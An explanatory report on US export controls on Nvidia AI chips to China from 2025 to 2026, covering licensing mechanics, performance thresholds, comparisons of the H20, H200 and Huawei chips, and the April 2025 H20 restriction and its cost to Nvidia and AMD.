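# US AI chip exports to China, 2025–2026: the H20 ban, its reversal and the H200 approval

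## How US chip export controls work and how computing power is counted

Since October 2022, companies have needed permission from the US government to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The rules most affect Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, including those in China. Nvidia responded to the first two rounds of rules by designing weaker chips that it could still sell there. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of one of these chips, the H20. That summer it let sales resume in return for a share of the proceeds, and in December 2025 it approved sales of the much stronger H200, which Nvidia also sells in the United States.

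The official reason for the restrictions is mainly military. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), describes Chinese use of advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that officials explaining the rule also repeated a wider aim stated by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

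The main objection to a ban is that it sends Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers and so funds the growth of Nvidia's rivals, above all Huawei. The analyst Patrick Moorhead predicted this switch when the H20 restriction came in, TechRepublic reported. But the US Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that China was seeking self-reliance in chips well before the controls, having set the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry in 2014.

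### Licences, presumptions and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS keeps a list of controlled products and sets licensing requirements based on why a product is controlled and where it is going. An export licence is permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer.

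The controls also apply to chips made or delivered outside the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the 2022 rule covers chips that foreign factories make with certain US technology or software. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a data centre in a third country. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

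Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy under which officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this combination of licence requirement and presumed refusal the "true mechanism" by which the US government prohibits sales. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on stated conditions, with no presumption of refusal.

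The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The licence requirement stayed in force, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes, so Nvidia still needs permission, which BIS can refuse.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. The regulation *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* lets BIS tell a single company that certain exports now need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in, for example, a Chinese supercomputer. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or order such a notice. If the notice is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days.

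Trade lawyers call these "is informed" letters. They are private and take effect at once, so the public tends to learn of them from the company. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips needed a licence for China, "effective immediately", according to the company statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, said at the time that BIS rarely used such letters. BIS issued the general rule six weeks after the letter to Nvidia.

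By April 2025 such letters had become more common. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) concluded that BIS had apparently used them for the H20 as well, probably to prevent stockpiling while officials worked out a new policy.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule required a licence for a chip that met two tests at once. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score 4,800 or more on a measure of calculating speed. Since 2023 BIS has called that measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it as follows:

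TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory complete each second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers multiplied. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately already, so in practice the result is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

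*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, lists the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The chip's TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. The older A100, at 312 trillion operations per second, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold.

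The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid them by designing chips that failed one. It made versions of the A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. A slower link delays the training of large models, because developers train them on many chips at once and the chips lose time waiting for one another's data. But Nvidia could leave calculating speed, which the other test measured, above the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

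The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to believe that chips below its control threshold "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the link-speed test, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough for a chip to be controlled (National Law Review, 2023). The new rule covered the A800 and H800.

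The 2023 rule also addressed an obvious workaround, which was to buy more, smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 offer as much calculating speed on paper as one chip with a TPP of 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A data centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under the strictest control if its performance density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets that threshold if this area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

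Below this level BIS set a middle band, for data centre chips with either of two combinations:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

For these chips the rule offered an exception to the licence requirement, on condition that the exporter notified BIS before shipping to China.

Nvidia responded the same month with the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores and therefore a lower calculating speed. It kept fast memory because neither TPP nor density counts memory. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200. But the Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for memory bandwidth and for running finished models.

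Both rules left Nvidia room to make chips that were strong in ways BIS did not measure. The April 2025 notice instead covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, according to a securities filing (NVIDIA, 2025).

### Units of computing power

AI developers use chips for two kinds of work. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce answers. The common unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is a total:

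training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real workload achieves. A developer running 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would get about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 per cent, the total would be half as much, so an estimate of what a shipment of chips can do depends as much on the assumed utilisation as on the number of chips.

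Utilisation is also hard to estimate. Blablová and Rahman cite tests of large matrix multiplications, the core operation of AI, in which H100s reached 700 to 750 trillion FLOP per second, or about 70 to 75 per cent of their limit. Utilisation is lower over a full training run, because chips also spend time waiting for data.

For Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese alternative, the two authors use DeepSeek's finding that it performs at about 60 per cent of an H100. They apply that percentage to the H100's theoretical maximum speed and get 593 trillion operations per second, about 80 per cent of the Ascend's own maximum of 752 trillion. This estimate looks generous. If DeepSeek was comparing the speeds the two chips actually reach, the Ascend would manage only 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60 per cent of its maximum.

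A chip's performance depends on how fast it can get data from memory, as well as how fast it can calculate. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, matters especially for inference on long texts. Leading AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Chinese chipmaking, including Huawei's Ascend line. BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but the H20 comes with HBM installed, so until April 2025 Chinese companies could still import memory on an Nvidia chip that they could no longer buy separately.

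To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same calculating speed. An Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 (752 ÷ 989), so 100,000 of them make 76,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it understates how useful a chip like the H20 is for inference.

### Dates, April 2025 to May 2026

Most of the 2025 dates below come from the Congressional Research Service and NVIDIA. The January 2026 dates come from Covington, and the February entry comes from Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

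| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China |
| 14 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the requirement will last indefinitely |
| May 2025 | BIS warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that it will receive licences to resume H20 sales |
| August 2025 | BIS approves the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, with 15 per cent of proceeds going to the US government |
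| September 2025 | China's market regulator announces that Nvidia has violated the country's antimonopoly law |
| Autumn 2025 | The US government refuses sales of a Blackwell chip for China |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent payment to the United States |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS issues the rule that moves the H200 to case-by-case review |
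| 14 January 2026 | Trump imposes a 25 per cent import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200 |
| 15 January 2026 | The rule and the tariff take effect |
| January 2026 | Chinese authorities reportedly tell companies that they will approve H200 imports only in special cases |
| 24 February 2026 | A Commerce Department official tells a House committee that Nvidia has sold no H200s to China |
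| 31 May 2026 | BIS restates that foreign units of Chinese companies also need licences |

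## What the H20 and H200 can do in training and inference

The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20 but reads data from its memory only about a fifth faster. It is therefore far better for training large models, but the H20 performs nearly as well in some kinds of inference.

### Specifications

The table gives computing speeds in trillions of operations per second. It includes the B300, Nvidia's leading Blackwell chip in 2025, and three Huawei chips: the Ascend 910C and its 2026 successors, the 950PR and 950DT.

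| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Price (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 11,500 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 44,000 at launch |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 24,000–30,000 (inferred) |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 268 | 8.0 | 1,800 | about 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | about 1,500 (integers only) | 128 | 3.2 | 540 or 784 | about 26,000 |
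| Ascend 950PR | not given | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 | unknown |
| Ascend 950DT | not given | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 20,000 (assumed) |

Nvidia's own pages list higher speeds, such as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, twice the figure above, because they count a feature that skips calculations on zeros. The table leaves that feature out because few large models can use it. The chip-to-chip figures for Nvidia add both directions together, whereas SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, the source for the B300's speeds and memory, counts only one.

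The H20's specifications come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Its price is an estimate from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by a Washington think tank that warns against large H200 sales. At the 8-bit speeds in the table, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so the sixfold estimate in the previous section is slightly low.

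Most of the 910C figures come from Blablová and Rahman, but the higher figure for chip-to-chip bandwidth comes from Tom's Hardware. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the specifications of both 950 chips. Epoch AI gives a price for the B300 and assumes one for the 950DT. The H200's price range follows from the Institute for Progress's finding that the H200 provides about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and 32 per cent more than the 910C.

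### Operations per byte

Calculating speed limits how fast a chip can run a job that performs many operations on each number fetched from memory. If the job performs few, the processor sits idle while data arrives, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

Dividing a chip's speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix calculations with Huawei chips, calls this the machine balance. At 16 bits the two Nvidia chips differ widely:

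H20: 148 trillion ÷ 4.0 trillion = 37 operations per byte

H200: 989 trillion ÷ 4.8 trillion = 206 operations per byte

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token (a word or part of a word), the chip performs two operations per weight: it multiplies the weight by another number and adds the result to a running total. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so processing a single token requires only about one operation per byte fetched from memory. At that ratio, an H20 or H200 would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

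A chip spends less time waiting for memory if it fetches each weight once and uses it for many tokens. Training allows this because the developer has all the text in advance and can process thousands of tokens together. The chip then performs far more than 206 operations for each byte it fetches, so only a faster processor would shorten the run.

Text generation is different because a model has to produce one token before it can start on the next. A company can process several users' requests together in a batch, but the Institute for Progress explains that batches stay small because requests arrive unpredictably and users want quick answers. For each user, the chip must also read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. This cache grows with the length of the text, and adding users to the batch does not reduce how much data the chip must read for each one.

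The effect of batch size shows up in a simple example. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes, so it fits on either chip. An H20 can read all the weights about 57 times per second and an H200 about 69 times. Each token takes 140 billion operations. Leaving out the cache and assuming that each chip reaches its full theoretical speed, the upper limits in tokens per second are:

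| Users served at once | H20 | H200 | H200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 69 | 1.2 times |
| 32 | 1,829 | 2,194 | 1.2 times |
| 64 | 2,114 | 4,389 | 2.1 times |
| 256 | 2,114 | 14,136 | 6.7 times |

The H20 reaches its compute limit at about 37 users, and the H200 at about 206. The H20 compares better in long conversations, because reading the caches takes up more of the time.

Memory size also matters, since the caches have to fit alongside the model's weights. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 at running Llama 2 70B, although its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high. In Nvidia's test, the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only 8.

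Inference also has an earlier stage, prefill, in which the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so computing speed matters more in this stage. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which Epoch AI thinks was because high-bandwidth memory was scarce. The 950PR can perform 625 operations at 8-bit precision for each byte it reads from memory, compared with 74 for the H20, which makes the H20 much better at generating text.

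### A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit numbers. The formula from the previous section gives the time:

H200: 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

H20: 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 148 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 16.9 million seconds, or about 195 days

The developer would need nearly 670,000 H20s to finish in 29 days. At $11,500 each, they would cost $7.7 billion, compared with $2.4 billion to $3 billion for 100,000 H200s at the prices in the table. Switching to 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both training times and leave the ratio unchanged.

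Assuming equal utilisation may slightly understate the H20's performance. Its memory and chip-to-chip links are fast relative to its processor, so the processor should spend less time waiting for data. But even at 70 per cent utilisation, which would be very high for a full training run, the H20s would take 112 days.

On the same assumptions, 100,000 Ascend 910Cs would take 38 days. If they performed at 60 per cent of an H100, as DeepSeek found, they would take 49 days. So for training alone, a Chinese developer would get several times more from a 910C than from an H20, provided that Huawei's software worked well enough. But the Council on Foreign Relations judged the H200 far better for training than any other chip then available in China.

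### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

The H20 matters because AI companies spend a substantial share of their computing power on work other than the kind of training in this example, such as generating text. Reasoning models generate long working notes before they answer, and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, generate even more text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, gives averages for the larger model of about 15,600 tokens for each attempt at a set of hard science questions and 76,000 for each task on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

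Training now also involves generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it is done to train the model. Nvidia used this method on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model in its series, after the initial training on text. The share of computing time spent on generation varies with the task, and good public measurements are lacking.

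ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* called the chip a loophole in the export controls for this reason. It said the H20 produces 20 per cent more tokens per second than the H100 at peak, with 25 per cent less delay between tokens when the batch is small. SemiAnalysis had made a similar claim when it first described the chip. The H20 has almost exactly 20 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100 (4.0 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s), so its output should be 20 per cent higher only where bandwidth is the limit.

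Reinforcement learning does not always meet that condition. No user is waiting for the attempts, so a developer can generate hundreds at once. If the attempts are short, the H200 would be much faster than the H20. When they are tens of thousands of tokens long, their caches take up so much memory and bandwidth that the H20 stays competitive. The developer still needs fast processors to adjust the weights afterwards.

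### The cost of matching a Blackwell cluster

An H200 is slower than a B300, but a Chinese developer could make up for that by buying more. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same total 8-bit speed.

It took cloud rental prices as a guide to the relative cost of servers. Renting eight B300s cost $41.24 an hour and renting eight H200s cost $22.58. The B300 server is 2.25 times as fast, so a developer needs 2.25 H200 servers to replace it. The institute divided the cost of a B300 cluster into servers, network and energy, using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters, and assumed that the network costs the same per chip in both cases. Multiplying out its inputs gives:

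| Item | Share of B300 cluster's cost | Cost with H200s, relative to B300s | H200 cluster, as share of B300 cluster's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 times | 87% |
| Network | 19% | 2.25 times | 43% |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 times | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 145% |

The network accounts for about half of the extra cost, because more chips need more cables and switches. With the August 2026 rental prices in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* and *NVIDIA B300*, the same calculation gives an extra cost of 44 to 67 per cent, depending on the type of cloud company. The institute published its estimate just before the H200 approval, so the figure does not include the 25 per cent payment to the US government. If that payment were calculated on the price of the servers and Chinese buyers paid all of it, the extra cost would rise by about another 20 percentage points.

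A premium of this size would not stop a large company, and the institute expected the Chinese government to cover part of it. Hoppers were also still widely used in the United States. In December 2025 they were the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. But Blackwell is no longer the newest generation. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to be mainly the B300's family and its successor, Rubin, for which Nvidia claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

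For inference, the institute found that Blackwell chips offer one to five times the H200's performance per dollar, depending on the workload. The low end reflects memory bandwidth, because the H200 server provides slightly more of it per dollar of rent than the B300 server.

### Nvidia's thirty-fold claim

Nvidia advertises a much larger gap. It says that the GB200, a system that links 72 Blackwell chips, is 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. The Institute for Progress treats this as a best case for Blackwell and divides it by three factors:

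- **Number format, 2 times.** Nvidia ran the Blackwells at 4 bits and the H200s at 8 bits.
- **Network, 3.5 to 6 times.** Nvidia tested a large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token and runs best when spread over many closely linked chips. Fast links join 72 chips in the GB200 but only 8 in a standard H200 server. The 3.5 is the loss in Nvidia's data when H200s work in larger groups without such links. The 6 comes from Nvidia's finding that the advantage falls from 30 to 5 times when the model may respond slowly, at 4 tokens per second.
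- **Price, 2.5 times.** Nvidia compared single chips, and an H200 costs less.

The advantage drops to 30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5), or 1.7 times, with the smaller network factor and disappears with the larger one.

Both results depend on favourable conditions. To remove the 3.5-fold loss, a Chinese company would have to link far more than eight H200s at full speed. Nvidia once marketed a Hopper system that could do this but no longer appears to sell it, and the institute only speculates that buyers could restore the capability. The 6-fold factor applies to slow responses, but industry experts told the institute that commercial services typically run at 70 to 200 or more tokens per second.

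The price factor also looks high. In the institute's own rental figures, a B200 costs 1.6 times as much as an H200 and a B300 costs 1.8 times as much, although the GB200 may cost more than either. With a price factor of 1.8, the 1.7-fold advantage would become 2.4-fold.

For large mixture-of-experts models running at normal commercial speeds, the institute estimates that Blackwell delivers 2.5 to 5 times as much performance per dollar as ordinary H200 servers. This range is the most relevant one for China's leading developers, whose models include DeepSeek-V4, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights (LMSYS, 2026). For smaller models and work that isn't time-sensitive, the two chips are closer to equal per dollar.

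### Training with 4-bit numbers

These comparisons assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers. A B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the H200 cannot calculate at 4 bits. The Institute for Progress chose 8 bits because it knew of no leading developer that had used Blackwell's 4-bit speed to train a large model. It estimated that if developers learned to do so, an H200 cluster would provide 20 per cent as much training per dollar as a B300 cluster, instead of 70 per cent.

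For inference the difference is smaller. An H200 can store weights at 4 bits, which halves the data it has to fetch, and convert them to 8 bits for the calculation. When memory bandwidth is the limit, this gives most of the benefit of calculating at 4 bits. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its weights this way, and LMSYS lists Hoppers among the chips that can run it. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used quantisation-aware training to limit the loss of quality. This adapts a model to 4-bit rounding and does not require a chip that calculates at 4 bits.

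A finished model loses little accuracy when rounded to 4 bits. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the larger model both scored 52.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On Terminal-Bench, the 4-bit version scored 22.1 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for the 16-bit version.

Training at 4 bits is harder because small rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Abecassis, Agrusa and colleagues, 2025) provided the main evidence in 2025 that it could work, using Nvidia's own 4-bit format to train a model with 12 billion weights.

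Nvidia has since trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model with 550 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens in the same format. In June 2026 its developers knew of no larger run of this kind. The model uses 55 billion weights per token, so by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token the run took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifteenth of the run in the example above. At three points the developers copied the model and continued training the copy at 16 bits. The 4-bit model's prediction error was on average less than 0.4 per cent higher than the copies'.

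But Nvidia kept the last 15 per cent of the network and several other parts at higher precision than 4 bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* that such exceptions are necessary even with the best current methods. When they trained a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits throughout, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that a method can look good early in a run and fall behind later, so small tests are weak evidence about large runs.

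These exceptions limit the gain in speed. Suppose that 15 per cent of the calculation stays at 16 bits and the rest moves from 8 bits to 4. The switch then makes a B300 about twice as fast, not three times. Matching a B300 cluster with H200s then costs nearly 3 times as much as the B300 cluster, up from about 1.5 times. The institute's 20 per cent figure implies that it would cost 5 times as much. The gain in speed would be smaller still for a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more parts at higher precision.

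It is unclear how many other developers have adopted 4-bit training. The published large runs are Nvidia's, and Nvidia gains if 4-bit training makes its newer chips more attractive. Nvidia's August 2026 instructions for training a version of *DeepSeek V4* on Blackwells still use an 8-bit format. According to the Institute for Progress, the Google and Amazon chips that Google and Anthropic relied on in 2025 did not support 4-bit training. The 8-bit comparison is therefore probably still the better guide to most training in late 2026, but it increasingly overstates how well the H200 compares with newer chips.

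Wider use of 4-bit training would also help Huawei relative to the H200. The institute assumed that Huawei's chips, like Hoppers, could not calculate at 4 bits, which was true of the 910C. Huawei says that the Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) and *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) both test training in this format. At 8 bits, the H200 is about twice as fast as the 950. If a Chinese developer could train at 4 bits on the 950 but had to use 8 bits on the H200, the chips would be about equally fast on paper.

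## April 2025: the licence requirement for the H20

Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models*. The H20 probably made up most of Nvidia's business in China, which brought in $17 billion, or 13 per cent of the company's revenue, in the fiscal year to 26 January 2025, according to The Financial Express' *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025). In April 2025 the US government stopped these sales by imposing a licence requirement.

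### Orders after DeepSeek

ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* reports that Chinese technology companies once neglected the H20. That changed in early 2025, when the success of DeepSeek's cheap models set off a rush to run them. The H20's fast memory suits this work. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, increased their orders, and Tencent alone ordered 100,000 to 200,000 chips. Smaller companies in healthcare and education were also buying H20 servers. In March, Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice in the name of H3C, a Chinese server maker, saying that its stock was nearly gone. H3C denied issuing the notice.

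Fear of a ban also drove orders. Reuters' sources attributed the increase to DeepSeek, but a Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling (*ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible.

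*Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, by Liu, reported at least $16 billion of orders in the first three months of 2025, while sources cited by The Financial Express put the total at $18 billion since the start of the year. Many of the orders were for an upgraded H20 with the newer memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

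### A reported reprieve, then two notices

In February two US senators, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley, jointly called for controls on the H20. According to *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025), the administration had been preparing such controls for months. But two unnamed sources told Feng and Allyn that the White House had put the plan on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. One of the sources said that Nvidia had promised new investment in US data centres.

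Feng and Allyn's report appeared on 9 April, the same day the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China. The two accounts could both be true if the White House had shelved only a general rule, because BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without issuing a general rule. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed both notices the next day. Some large Chinese cloud companies were still expecting deliveries by the end of the year, and Nvidia's sales team in China did not seem to know about the requirement.

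The requirement covered exports to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes and to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in any of them. A Commerce Department spokesperson said it also applied to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and to equivalent chips. Nellis and Freifeld noted in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences.

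### Why a bandwidth test caught the H20

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the main threshold of 4,800. The middle band covered chips with this TPP only if their performance density was 3.2 or more. If the H20 has the same circuit area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, so no part of the 2023 rule covered it.

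Its bandwidth looks very different:

| Measure | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

The April notice covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or some combination of the two. Nvidia had left both untouched. To get below the limits, it would have had to slow the memory or the links, which would have reduced the inference performance that customers were paying for. "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," Huang told investors in NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

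*The H20 Problem*, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) published on 15 April 2025, recommended a similar general rule. BIS could either add memory bandwidth to the criteria it already used or control any data centre chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of a kind it already restricted when sold separately.

### The supercomputer risk

The government told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. US rules have restricted chip sales for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, and they cover chips well below the TPP thresholds. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 100 quadrillion on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

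IFP calculated that 2,703 H20s would reach that level, assuming a 32-bit speed of 74 trillion operations per second per chip. In a standard layout, they would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet. IFP estimated the pending Chinese orders at 1.33 million chips. Buyers would have had to split them among 494 separate clusters to use them all without creating a supercomputer.

The figure of 74 trillion operations per second is for TF32, a format that gains speed by using less precise numbers. At full 32-bit precision the H20 performs 44 trillion, which raises the threshold to about 4,500 chips and lowers the number of clusters to about 290. That many small clusters would still make little sense for companies that train large models.

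IFP's evidence of an earlier breach is less conclusive. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, 2,700 H20s would have needed about 250 days, so IFP thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster. IFP also cited an independent analysis that suggested Tencent had used H20s. But Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took, and its published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning, a later and usually much smaller stage. According to NVIDIA's account of the notice, the government cited a risk, not a violation.

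A set of 2,703 H20s calculates only about as fast as 400 H100s. At that level, almost any serious AI data centre would count as a supercomputer, so the stated reason was broad enough to block most large-scale use of the chip.

### The cost to Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and for materials it had committed to buy. It reported a charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter to 27 April (NVIDIA, 2025). The charge was lower because the company had found other uses for some of the materials, according to its quarterly filing (NVIDIA, 2025). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, although the H20 had no market outside China.

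The lost sales were larger than the charge. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter, bringing lost sales to about $10.5 billion. Adding the charge to this figure would count some chips twice, because the charge includes the cost of chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold.

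Nvidia could absorb the loss, as its revenue for the quarter was still 69 per cent higher than a year earlier, at $44.1 billion. AMD warned of charges of up to about $800 million for the MI308 (AMD, 2025) and booked roughly that amount in the second quarter (AMD, 2025). AMD's charge, like Nvidia's, was about 10 per cent of quarterly revenue. Without it, AMD would have made an operating profit instead of a loss of $134 million.

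### Computing power delivered before the ban

Nvidia's filings give H20 revenue but not the number of chips. The analysts' estimate for 2024 implies a price of about $12,000 each, which is also the price IFP used. By 16-bit speed, each H20 counts as this fraction of an H100:

148 ÷ 989 = 0.15

The last column of the table compares memory bandwidth instead, in which one H20 equals 1.19 H100s.

| H20s | Revenue | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100s with the same memory bandwidth |
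|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped in 2024 | $12 billion | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 1.19 million |
| Sold from 27 January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 383,000 | 57,000 | 0.46 million |
| Total delivered | $16.6 billion | 1.38 million | 207,000 | 1.65 million |
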